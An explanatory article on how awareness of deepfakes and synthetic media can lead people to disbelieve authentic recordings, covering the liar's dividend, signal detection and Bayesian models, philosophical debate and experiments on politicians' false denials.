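# Generalized disbelief: how synthetic media can make people doubt what is real

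## What generalized disbelief is and how it differs from deception

Generalized disbelief is a reduced willingness to believe a whole kind of material, such as footage of a war or recordings of politicians, including authentic items. Concern about it grew alongside synthetic media, which are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. The best-known examples are deepfakes, audio or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Most writing about deepfakes is about deception, in which someone accepts a fake as authentic. Generalized disbelief is the opposite mistake on a large scale. A person who knows that software can fake a recording may reject a real one, even if nobody has tried to fool them.

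A video of Vladimir Putin meeting staff of Russian airlines on 5 March 2022, in the second week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, shows how people can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In the copies that spread on Twitter and Facebook, Putin's hand seemed to pass through the stem of a microphone, and many users took this as proof that he was hiding somewhere safe and had filmed the scene in front of a green screen. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, note that supporters of Ukraine later called Putin a hologram. The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Did Zelenskyy 'Troll' Putin Over a Supposedly Fake Video?*, found sharper copies in which the hand plainly passes behind the microphone, as well as a photographer's pictures of the meeting. Tereszcuk (2022), in *Fact Check*, traced the illusion to compression, which apps use to shrink video files when people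 share them.

The users who pointed at the microphone doubted one clip for a specific, if bad, reason, which falls short of generalized disbelief. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war and found examples of the wider attitude. They counted 60 instances of users labelling real media as fake, often the microphone clip, and 11 of users correctly identifying a deepfake. In 85 instances, fear of deepfakes had undermined users' trust in footage from the conflict, and some no longer trusted any of it. Every tweet came from a search for the word "deepfake", so these counts describe people who were already talking about fakery and don't show how common such distrust is among viewers at large.

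### Two separate errors

An item is either authentic or fake, and a viewer either believes it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. All four occurred during the war in Ukraine.

| | The viewer believes it | The viewer disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic item** | Correct belief: someone takes the airline footage for what it is | Wrongful disbelief: someone calls the airline footage a deepfake |
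| **Fake item** | Deception: someone takes video-game footage for film of a real Ukrainian fighter jet | Correct disbelief: someone sees through a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering |

Twomey and colleagues record both fakes in the table. The jet footage came from the game *Digital Combat Simulator*, and Ukraine's defence ministry tweeted it. Hackers put the surrender video on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022, but it was crude and Zelensky quickly debunked it.

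Deception involves believing a fake, while wrongful disbelief involves rejecting something genuine, so one person can easily make both errors, and a measure that reduces one may increase the other. The same problem arises with cash. Shopkeepers have good reason to catch counterfeits because central banks do not reimburse them, but *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, a study of how people inspect money, points out that cash also works badly as a means of payment if people keep refusing genuine notes. Rejecting genuine recordings can harm people who never tried to mislead anyone. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection by people with different hearing abilities, lists dismissed messages and doubted clinical instructions among the likely results of frequent false alarms, though the researchers did not observe such harms directly.

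### The liar's dividend

The usual account of how fakes could do damage through disbelief comes from two American law professors. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) surveyed the harms that deepfakes might bring, such as sabotaged reputations, public panics and diplomatic crises, and ended the survey with one they considered "different in kind". Their other examples, they wrote, depended on a deepfake convincing people that a fictional event had happened. In this one, someone lies by denying that a real event happened. This was a forecast, and they posted the first version of the article in July 2018.

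When people learn, from the news or from campaigns meant to protect them, that software can produce convincing video of things that never happened, they come to treat video as open to doubt. Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake. This would seem absurd to an audience that had never heard of deepfakes, but an audience that has heard the warnings is, in Chesney and Citron's words, "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence". They called the benefit to the person making the false denial the liar's dividend, and argued that it grows in proportion to the success of public education about deepfakes. They also expected people to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse for rejecting whatever they did not want to believe, a habit that *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, also counts among the harms. In *Watch out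 for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) favour public education as a remedy but concede that raising awareness can add to uncertainty and distrust.

Chesney and Citron move within a few paragraphs from the lying wrongdoer to a public that struggles to believe its own eyes, and then to an erosion of the trust that democracy needs. These are different claims that need different evidence. A false denial may help the denier. Seeing fakes may lower belief in real material even when nobody has denied anything. Trust in general may be falling, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with AI; Chesney and Citron describe distrust of the news as a trend already under way. The Putin clip shows that one effect can occur without another. It met with plenty of wrongful disbelief, but there was no liar's dividend, because Putin's critics made the accusation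 and the footage contained nothing he needed to deny.

### The truth default

Warnings about fakes can only reduce belief if people are inclined to believe in the first place. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls that inclination the truth default. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger it does not even occur to them that they might be wrong to believe. Levine regards this default as useful, even though it means people occasionally believe a lie, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time.

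Levine's favourite illustration comes from laboratory experiments, in which psychologists often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect them.

Suspicion changes which errors people make. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reviews experiments in which suspicious participants caught more lies but also rejected more true statements, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Similarly, according to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a large replication found that people with trusting personalities were neither better nor worse than others at detecting lies, but were more inclined to judge statements true.

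In *Response*, a reply to Levine, Stel and van Dijk (2021) point to a rival to the theory that belief is a default. In the rival theory, people look for reliable cues and, if they find none, make an educated guess based on the fact that most communication is honest. If belief is a default, a news story about deepfakes triggers doubt that might fade once attention moves elsewhere. But if belief is a guess from experience, anyone who comes to think fakes are common should be harder to convince for as long as they think so.

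Levine's evidence comes from people talking to one another and may not apply to video. He reports never having seen a bias towards answering "lie" in any of his own data. Yet in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants who made mistakes were more likely to call an authentic video a deepfake than the reverse, and the d/Deaf participants in *What I See is What I Hear* rejected one real clip in three. The question itself may be part of the explanation because, as Levine observes, a researcher who asks about honesty has already brought deception to mind. Experiments that ask "real or fake?" therefore test people who are no longer in the truth default, and may overstate how often an ordinary viewer, scrolling without that prompt, would doubt a genuine clip.

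### Measuring discrimination and bias

A viewer who starts rejecting more fakes may have become better at spotting them or may just be saying "fake" more often. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose that each item looks more or less genuine to a viewer. Authentic items look more genuine on average, but some fakes look more genuine than some real recordings. The viewer sets a cut-off, which *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* calls the criterion, and says "real" to everything above it. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart authentic and fake items are in how genuine they look to the viewer. Response bias, written c, is where the viewer puts the cut-off.

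Researchers estimate both from two rates. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of authentic items to which the viewer says "real", and let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of fakes to which the viewer also says "real". The standard formulas, which *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses for a quite different perceptual task, are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

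The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d' of zero means the viewer cannot tell authentic from fake, and a d' of 3 is close to perfect. A negative c means the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a positive c means they lean towards "fake".

A viewer might at first accept 80% of authentic items and 40% of fakes as real. After a run of alarming news about deepfakes, the same viewer might accept 60% of authentic items and 20% of fakes.

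| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | about 1.1 | −0.29 |
| After | 60% | 20% | about 1.1 | +0.29 |

The viewer now catches 80% of fakes, up from 60%, only because the cut-off has moved. Their ability to tell fakes from authentic items has not changed. If acceptance of authentic items had dropped to 60% while acceptance of fakes stayed at 40%, d' would have fallen to about 0.5, a real loss of ability.

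These figures are within the range that researchers find. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people judging real and synthetic faces with advice from a human or an AI had an average d' of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, very near the viewer's starting point. People lean the other way on news headlines. In *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) gathered experiments in which participants accepted roughly 60% of true news and 30% of fake news, which works out at a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about +0.14. With equal numbers of authentic and fake items, the imaginary viewer is right 70% of the time, which is within the range of 58% to 89% that *Is this real?* reports for human accuracy across studies of deepfake video.

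Some researchers score the answers the other way round. In the studies of banknotes and of deepfake labels, a "hit" means spotting a fake, and a "false alarm" means calling an authentic item fake. Swapping the labels does not change d' but reverses the sign of c.

### When more scepticism helps

Whether the viewer's new caution helps depends on what they are looking at. The next table shows the total mistakes among 100 items, counting both authentic items rejected and fakes accepted.

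| Mix of items | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 authentic, 10 fake | 18 + 4 = 22 | 36 + 2 = 38 |
| 50 authentic, 50 fake | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 30 authentic, 70 fake | 6 + 28 = 34 | 12 + 14 = 26 |

If a person becomes equally more likely to judge real and fake items as fake, their overall accuracy falls where fakes are rare and rises where fakes are common. An experiment that showed equal numbers of real and fake items and reported only overall accuracy would find no effect, because the added errors on real items would cancel the gains on fakes.

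Counting mistakes this way treats them as equally serious, though often they are not. If ten items in a hundred are fake, the extra scepticism prevents two deceptions but causes 18 more wrongful rejections, so it reduces total harm only if believing a fake does more than nine times the damage of rejecting something real. That could easily be true when a voice on the telephone asks for a bank transfer. Levine reaches a similar rule for conversation, that trust serves people well where most communication is honest and being duped does little harm, and suspicion does where deception is "pervasive or pernicious".

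Much therefore depends on how common fakes are. In their *Research note* (2022), Acerbi and colleagues simulated a population for whom 5% of news was misinformation, a share they took from studies of online news in the United States and Europe. They scored the population by the reliable news it accepted minus the misinformation it accepted. Ending all belief in misinformation improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60% to 61%, though the averages in the model put the figure nearer 1.6 points. At 1.6 points, a campaign that ended all belief in misinformation would do no net good if it also lowered acceptance of reliable news from 60% to a little over 58%.

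The 5% figure comes from classifying news by the reputation of its source. It leaves out personal posts, group chats and memes, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that it may not hold in the global south. The model also does not account for a single fake that does extraordinary damage. They answer that an accurate report can counter any piece of misinformation, so the more harmful a falsehood is, the more valuable it is to believe the correction. That holds only if the correction reaches the same people before they act on the fake.

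## Why fakes can weaken true evidence: arguments and models

A recording is strong evidence of an event if it would probably not exist unless the event had happened. For most of the history of film and tape, a convincing forgery took so much skill and money that viewers could usually ignore the possibility. Synthetic media have made forgery cheap, which can also weaken authentic recordings as evidence, because viewers often cannot tell them from fakes. Philosophers disagree about how much people lose as a result. Some of the disagreement is about quantities, so simple arithmetic helps clarify what each side is claiming.

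### How much a video tells a viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis gives the most exact version of the argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing how probable the event is. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video will appear to show something that never happened. A video therefore raises the probability of what it shows by less than it used to, and so carries less information. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) adds that people trust video partly because it has been slow and costly to fake, unlike a sketch or a spoken statement.

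Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a mayor took a bribe, and then sees a video of the mayor taking it. If the mayor is guilty, the chance that such a video would surface is 0.5. Let r be the chance that such a video would surface if the mayor is innocent. The viewer's new belief in the mayor's guilt should be:

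P(guilty | video) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × r)

Suppose 1,000 towns have equally suspect mayors. In 200 of them the mayor is guilty, and 100 genuine videos surface. The other 800 mayors are innocent, and the number of fakes depends on r.

| r | Genuine videos | Fakes | Belief in guilt after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 200 | 33% |

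Skyrms measures information by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. On that measure, the video carries about 2.3 bits in the top row, 1.8 in the middle and 0.7 at the bottom. If r reached 0.5, the video would carry no information, and belief would stay at 20%. The footage from a guilty mayor's town could be identical and authentic in every row, but it persuades less in the lower rows because of what forgers do in other towns.

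The value of r varies between videos. Many people might want to forge a damaging clip of a candidate a week before an election, but hardly anyone would bother to forge footage of a routine council meeting. A sensible viewer would therefore discount some videos more than others, and generalized disbelief is a mistake partly because it applies the same discount to all of them.

Some philosophers accept Fallis's reasoning but doubt that the loss is serious. *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga's direct reply to Fallis, grants that deepfakes produce more false positives (videos of things that did not happen) but argues that the threat may still be negligible. Their argument would hold in the example if r doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, because belief would fall only from 96% to 93%. Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) argues that the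 harm is far from automatic in a country with sophisticated mass media, and that technical quality is only part of what makes a fake believable.

On another view, even very rare fakes would matter. Philosophers have long discussed a driver who passes through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows it, because the belief could so easily have been false. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) applies this idea to Duncan Pritchard's theory that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong. On this theory, an error can be an easy possibility even when it is very improbable. For instance, someone holding a lottery ticket cannot know from the long odds alone that it has lost. If any sophisticated deepfakes circulate, a true belief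 based on an authentic video may likewise fall short of knowledge.

That would be a real result about the concept of knowledge, but it is little help in predicting what viewers will do. A person who is 96% sure of the mayor's guilt will act on that belief whether or not it counts as knowledge. *Real Fakes*, a 2022 article on online misinformation that takes up Fallis's proposal, similarly concedes that behaviour arguably depends more on what people believe than on whether their beliefs are warranted.

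### Warranted and excess doubt

Suppose r was 0.005 before deepfakes and is now 0.05. A well-informed viewer's belief in the mayor's guilt should fall from 96% to 71%. This doubt is warranted, though the viewer knows less than they would if there were fewer fakes. Another viewer, who has read a lot of alarming news, thinks r is 0.25, so their belief falls to 33%. Of that fall of 63 percentage points, 25 are warranted and 38 are excess doubt, which comes from overestimating how common fakes are.

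The difference can decide what people do. If voters remove a mayor whenever guilt seems more likely than not, the well-informed ones will still act on the video. In the 140 towns where one surfaced, they will remove 100 guilty mayors and 40 innocent ones. Voters with excess doubt will keep all 140. (A viewer who still assumes that r is 0.005 makes the opposite mistake and is 96% sure of something that deserves 71%.)

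Accurate information about the number of fakes could correct excess doubt, but warranted doubt will last until fakes become rarer or easier to tell from authentic material. The distinction also complicates research, because psychologists who find that people believe authentic videos less than before must still establish whether the added doubt is excessive.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer one of the few formal models that deal with the liar's dividend by name, and it gives an idea of how much doubt might be warranted. A voter sees a political recording that has passed an automatic detector. The model has four quantities:

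- π is the share of political recordings in circulation that are synthetic.
- s is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches.
- f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags.
- c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a provenance record, which the model assumes nobody can forge.

For a recording that passes the detector but has no provenance record:

P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

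If a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and there are no provenance records, a recording it does not flag is 97% likely to be genuine when 10% of political recordings in circulation are fake. That probability falls to 88% when 30% are fake, and drops below 50% only when more than 76% are. Refusing to believe any such recording would therefore be warranted only in extraordinary circumstances, although the risk can be much higher than average for the few recordings that forgers most want to make.

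In the model, widespread use of provenance records makes recordings without them less credible. When three tenths of recordings are synthetic and the detector catches 90% of fakes, an unflagged recording without a provenance record is 96% likely to be genuine if nobody uses such records. If nine in ten genuine recordings carry one, the figure falls to 69%, because a missing record is now a reason for suspicion. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as the way provenance is supposed to work, since it penalizes people who don't sign their recordings. But it also penalizes a bystander whose old phone cannot sign anything.

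Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this probability, so it is 12% when the recording is 88% credible. Nobody in the model denies anything, so the dividend measures the doubt that a liar could exploit. This is closer to Fallis's lost information than to the lie that Chesney and Citron had in mind. The model also takes the share of fakes as given and assumes that voters update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, which Darapaneni and colleagues admit most voters probably don't do.

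### Recordings as a check on what people say

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Regina Rini (2020) worries about how deepfakes affect conversations in which nobody plays a recording. People learn about most public events from what others tell them, and she argues that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways.

Recordings sometimes show that a statement is false. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from his own hidden recording system, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he too had to resign.

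Rini thinks a subtler effect matters more. Anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it, so even a person who does not value honesty has a reason to be careful. Her example is Donald Trump's dispute with James Comey, whom he dismissed as director of the FBI in 2017. Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Comey, who must have known about Nixon's tapes, had good reason to think a recording might exist, so Trump's hint ended up making Comey's account more credible.

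Recordings could become a weaker deterrent to lying even if nobody makes a fake. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody recorded a meeting. If the public would accept the recording, lying about the meeting carries a 40% risk of exposure. If the official has a 50% chance of discrediting the recording by calling it a deepfake, the risk drops to 20%. Lying becomes safer even if no recording exists. But the number of phones keeps growing, and if the chance that somebody recorded the meeting rises to 80%, the risk returns to 40%. Rini gives little weight to this offsetting trend.

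Rini expects the damage to come through what she calls backstop crises, public disputes in which a recording seems to settle a matter and then someone plausibly calls it fake. She imagines that an audio tape of Trump conspiring with Russian intelligence emerges late in the 2020 campaign. Although she is no admirer of Trump, she says she would seriously doubt the tape, because so many people would have had a motive to forge it. That doubt would be warranted, but she fears that after several such disputes people would doubt later recordings too, including ones nobody had much reason to fake.

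Rini describes the result as a change in the kind of evidence that recordings provide. She once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match her memory of the place, and a photograph quickly convinced her that the painter had rearranged the view. Relying on a painting means trusting the painter, while looking at a photograph is more like seeing the thing oneself. If recordings become no more reliable than paintings, they are just more testimony and can no longer settle disputes between witnesses.

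One objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for a century, and about Photoshop for decades, without any such collapse. Rini replies that video feels more like reality than a still picture does, and that machine learning allows forgers to flood the public with conflicting clips. She also argues that video has helped sustain trust in photographs, because people can check one against the other. In 2019, for example, a picture that appeared to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger spread on Twitter, and a journalist who suspected it was doctored went looking for the video. If people stop trusting video, they will have no comparable source to check it against.

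Other videos might restore belief in a recording. When a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager Corey Lewandowski of grabbing her arm in 2016, the campaign said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles. In the example of the mayor, a second and fully independent video would raise belief from 71% back to 96%, even with r at 0.05. Rini answers that a forger with good software can make the second angle as easily as the first, in which case it adds almost nothing. Corroboration therefore helps only if the recordings come from people who are unlikely to have worked together.

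Rini thinks it was reasonable to trust recordings, though some members of her audiences suggested that people should never have trusted them so much and that losing the habit would be healthy. Even if the trust wasn't reasonable, nobody alive in a rich country has had to manage without it, and she sees no reason to expect a smooth return to the habits of the early nineteenth century. Losing it would also harm marginalized groups more, since video has helped their members convince a disbelieving public, as with footage of police brutality against Black Americans.

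Rini calls her claims about these consequences speculative. She suspects that people give less false testimony than they did before recording devices were widespread, but she supports this with cases rather than measurements. Without knowing how much recordings increased honesty, nobody can say how much honesty would be lost if people stopped trusting recordings.

### Trust in the people behind the camera

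Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes Rini's starting point, which is a contrast between relying on one's own eyes and relying on another person's word. He argues that recordings have never fitted either description. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, but on nobody in particular. Viewers of a news photograph likewise rely on a practice in which photographers and editors follow certain rules and punish colleagues who break them. If he is right, deepfakes break rules that people were already breaking with misleading edits and clips taken out of context. They make recordings somewhat less reliable without changing the kind of evidence that recordings are.

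Much of Habgood-Coote's case is historical. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that appeared to show his customers with ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the Parisian photographer Eugène Appert pasted the heads of revolutionaries onto the bodies of actors to make pictures of atrocities. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. But by the 1930s, doctored news pictures had become less common. Habgood-Coote credits journalists, who turned "fake" from a neutral trade term into an insult in the 1890s, and news photographers, who then built a professional identity around not faking pictures.

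His argument changes the mayor example in two ways. If fakery was always more common than people remember, then r was never as low as 0.005. If it had started at 0.02, the rise to 0.05 would lower belief from 86% to 71%, rather than from 96% to 71%. And if trust depends on the practice behind a recording, viewers can use a different r for each source. A video from a news agency with strict rules might still warrant 96% belief, while the same footage from an anonymous account warrants 33%.

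He also questions whether testimony needs to rest on a different kind of evidence. People may check sources against one another, and if so, it would be no disaster for video to become one source among many. Habgood-Coote acknowledges that, from Rini's point of view, anyone who answers her by ranking the reliability of sources has already conceded that video's status has changed.

Parts of his case are weaker than they looked in 2023. He describes deepfakes as mostly clumsy and hard to make well, but Darapaneni and colleagues note that a convincing clip required a studio's budget in 2022 and only a consumer laptop by 2024. He also treats the loss of information that Fallis describes as only a matter of degree, and so no threat to a shared reality. But the fall from 96% to 33% is also a matter of degree, and it turns a near-certainty into something the viewer thinks is probably false.

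The history shows that trust can survive an age of fakes, but the recovery depended on news photographers having names, employers and reputations to lose. An anonymous account has none of these, so the same sanctions have little effect on it. Habgood-Coote does offer a modern counterpart, a hashtag that Black women on Twitter used from 2014 to expose accounts falsely claiming to belong to Black people.

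A system that depends on trust in sources also needs some agreement about which sources deserve it. Cheng (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, similarly treats proof in court as a matter of trust, and worries about sources that particular jurors or judges are inclined to distrust, especially as society polarizes. If half the public assigns a news agency an r of 0.005 and the other half 0.25, the same authentic video will convince one half and leave the other thinking that the mayor is probably innocent. Habgood-Coote's optimism holds only if such disagreements stay small.

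### What a denial adds

A false denial can lower belief further, and it works in a different way. Suppose the mayor in the video announces that it is a deepfake, and a viewer who has seen it is about 70% sure of the mayor's guilt. Assume that every innocent mayor in this position would deny the charge. Let q be the share of guilty mayors who would deny it too. Then:

P(guilty | denial) = 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3)

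Out of 100 mayors who appear in such videos, 70 are guilty and 30 are innocent. If 30% of the guilty deny, the public hears denials from 21 guilty mayors and all 30 innocent ones, so the chance that a mayor who denies is guilty is 21 in 51, or 41%. If all the guilty deny, all 100 mayors do, and the chance is 70%, the same as before any denial.

| Share of the guilty who deny (q) | Belief in guilt after a denial |
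|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% |

A guilty mayor who lies benefits from being mistaken for an innocent one, but only while most other guilty mayors don't tell the same lie.

The model can combine a viewer's belief about how common fakes are with the effect of a denial. If 30% of the guilty deny, a denial lowers the viewer's belief that the mayor is guilty from 96% to 88% when the viewer thinks fakes are very rare (r of 0.005). The drop is from 71% to 43% with r at 0.05, and from 33% to 13% with r at 0.25. This partly supports Chesney and Citron's prediction that liars profit as the public learns about deepfakes, since the mayor ends up better off the more common the viewer thinks fakes are. But the denial has the largest effect in the middle case, where it lowers belief by 29 points, to below 50%. A viewer who distrusts nearly all video already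 doubts the mayor's guilt, so a denial can lower that belief less.

### Why overuse should wear the dividend out

In this model only guilty mayors stay silent, so the public can infer guilt from silence. A denial lowers the public's belief in guilt to 41%, which gives other guilty mayors a strong reason to deny too. As more of them do, belief in guilt after a denial rises towards 70% and the dividend disappears. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by the act of sending it, whether it is true or false, as *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) explains. If such a lie works, everyone with something to hide will tell it, until the audience learns nothing from hearing it.

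The same paper describes a model by the economist Navin Kartik in which the sender is penalized for misrepresenting the facts. The penalty reduces lying but makes the remaining lies more believable. If the risk of a perjury charge deters seven guilty people in ten from denying their guilt, the audience knows that most guilty people would not deny it, and so has more reason to believe anyone who does.

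The end of the liar's dividend would also do some harm. Guilty people would still deny accusations, because silence would reveal their guilt, and innocent people would lose the most. An innocent mayor's truthful denial lowers suspicion from 70% to 41% when few of the guilty lie, but leaves it at 70% when all of them do.

The dividend may also persist despite heavy use if audiences do not update as the model requires. Each scandal involves a different person, and many disputes about recordings never reach a clear verdict, so the public gets little practice in judging denials. If people go on assuming that 30% of the guilty deny, when in fact they all do, their belief will drop to 41% every time. Even careful reasoners may not converge on the truth. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) analyses a game in which receivers are unsure of both the facts and the sender's motives. A dishonest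 sender can choose messages that an honest one might have sent if the facts were different, and receivers may still disagree about the facts after infinitely many messages. The model is about misinformation in general, but a politician who calls a recording fake is sending this kind of message.

Partisan loyalty can have a similar effect. Suppose the mayor's supporters believe that only a tenth of guilty politicians on their own side would lie about a recording, while opponents believe that all of them would. After the same denial, supporters put the chance of guilt at 19% and opponents still put it at 70%. A politician who needs only the supporters can keep making false denials for as long as they believe their own side rarely lies. Some supporters may stay loyal without believing the denial. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, distinguishes denials that work by creating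 uncertainty from those that rally core supporters against an opponent. Loyalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since EGAP's summary of their experiments, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports a benefit even among voters from other parties.

A denial can also help the person making it without changing anyone's mind. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice. The claim may be useful in the proceedings even if the judges reject it, for instance because the prosecution has to spend time and money proving the video authentic. Overuse does not reduce this kind of advantage. The tenth such challenge may take as much work to answer as the first,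 even if hardly anyone believes it.

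## Experiments on falsely calling real evidence fake

Schiff and colleagues were the first to test Chesney and Citron's forecast directly and experimentally. In five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed people a genuine scandal, randomly varied whether the politician falsely called it fake, and compared the groups' opinions of the politician.

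### Four real scandals and two kinds of denial

Each participant learned about one of four former politicians who had said something offensive or embarrassing. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* lists them as Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript of it. The researchers cropped out news banners so that feelings about a broadcaster would not affect the answers. The politician then either stayed silent or dismissed the story in a statement. The researchers had written these statements themselves, and they told participants so at the end.

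The dismissals followed two strategies that real politicians use. In the first, which Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty, the politician appeals to general confusion, saying "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (quoted by EGAP). In the second, oppositional rallying, the politician blames opponents, claiming they would say anything to do harm, and tells supporters that they know who is on their side. Schiff and colleagues expected the first strategy to work best on independents and the second on the politician's own party. They also thought voters from the other party might punish a politician who tried either strategy.

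Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into an index of support and compared each denial with silence. They report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. Study 1 had 2,503 participants, and Study 4 repeated it 21 months later with 4,432.

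| Effect on support, compared with silence | Study 1 (February 2021) | Study 4 (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, text scandal | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Rallying, text scandal | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Uncertainty, video scandal | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Rallying, video scandal | No significant effect | +0.14 |

Both strategies reduced opposition to the politician in both studies when people read a transcript. In Study 1, 44% of those who saw no response from the politician said they would not support that politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%.

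Studies 2 and 5 used only text, and their results mostly agreed. Across the four studies that compared a denial with silence, seven of the eight tests with text scandals showed a gain in support. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying. The weakest result was in Study 2, where the uncertainty claim raised support by only 0.08, just short of statistical significance. In the four studies that recruited through the survey platform Lucid, only 37% to 44% of participants passed both attention checks. The effects were similar or somewhat larger among those who passed, so careless answers probably did not create the dividend.

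The *Supporting Material* breaks the answers down by party and shows that a denial affected each group differently. The figures below cover text scandals in Study 4 and exclude people who neither agreed nor disagreed that they would support the politician.

| Participants | Opposed, after silence | Opposed, after an uncertainty claim | Supportive, after silence | Supportive, after an uncertainty claim |
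|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 33% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Independents | 58% | 46% | 11% | 13% |
| Other party | 87% | 82% | 3% | 6% |

The lie won back supporters in the politician's own party. Independents mostly moved from opposition to neutrality. Voters from the other party remained opposed, but the share who strongly disagreed that they would support the politician fell from 72% to 55%. A politician who needs to win a vote would care most about regaining their own party's supporters, although less intense opposition may also help a politician survive calls to resign.

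Schiff and colleagues did not find the punishment they had thought possible. Across the studies, rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party, even though the statement attacked opponents. Among voters from the other party, the effect was larger for those who knew less about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron's account suggests the opposite, since they expected liars to benefit when the public is informed about deepfakes. But this was one exploratory comparison among many, so it is only weak evidence against their account.

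### Denials, apologies and silence

Politicians have always been able to deny things, so if synthetic media and misinformation have made lying more helpful to them, a politician who talks about fakery should do better than one who simply says "I never said that". Of the five experiments, only Study 3, in October 2021, tested this. Its 2,996 participants read a text account of a scandal, followed by an uncertainty claim, a plain denial or an apology. The apology borrowed from Murtha's real response to the remarks.

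The uncertainty claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial earned 0.05 more than the apology, a difference small enough to be chance. The uncertainty claim earned 0.06 more than the plain denial, which could also be chance. The data are roughly compatible with anything from no advantage to an advantage of 0.14, so Study 3 cannot establish that invoking misinformation earns more support than a plain denial.

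Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars today may gain no more than liars always have, or that plain denials may also have become more effective because audiences who worry about misinformation doubt the evidence without being prompted. An experiment at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations, and nobody ran the same test before deepfakes existed.

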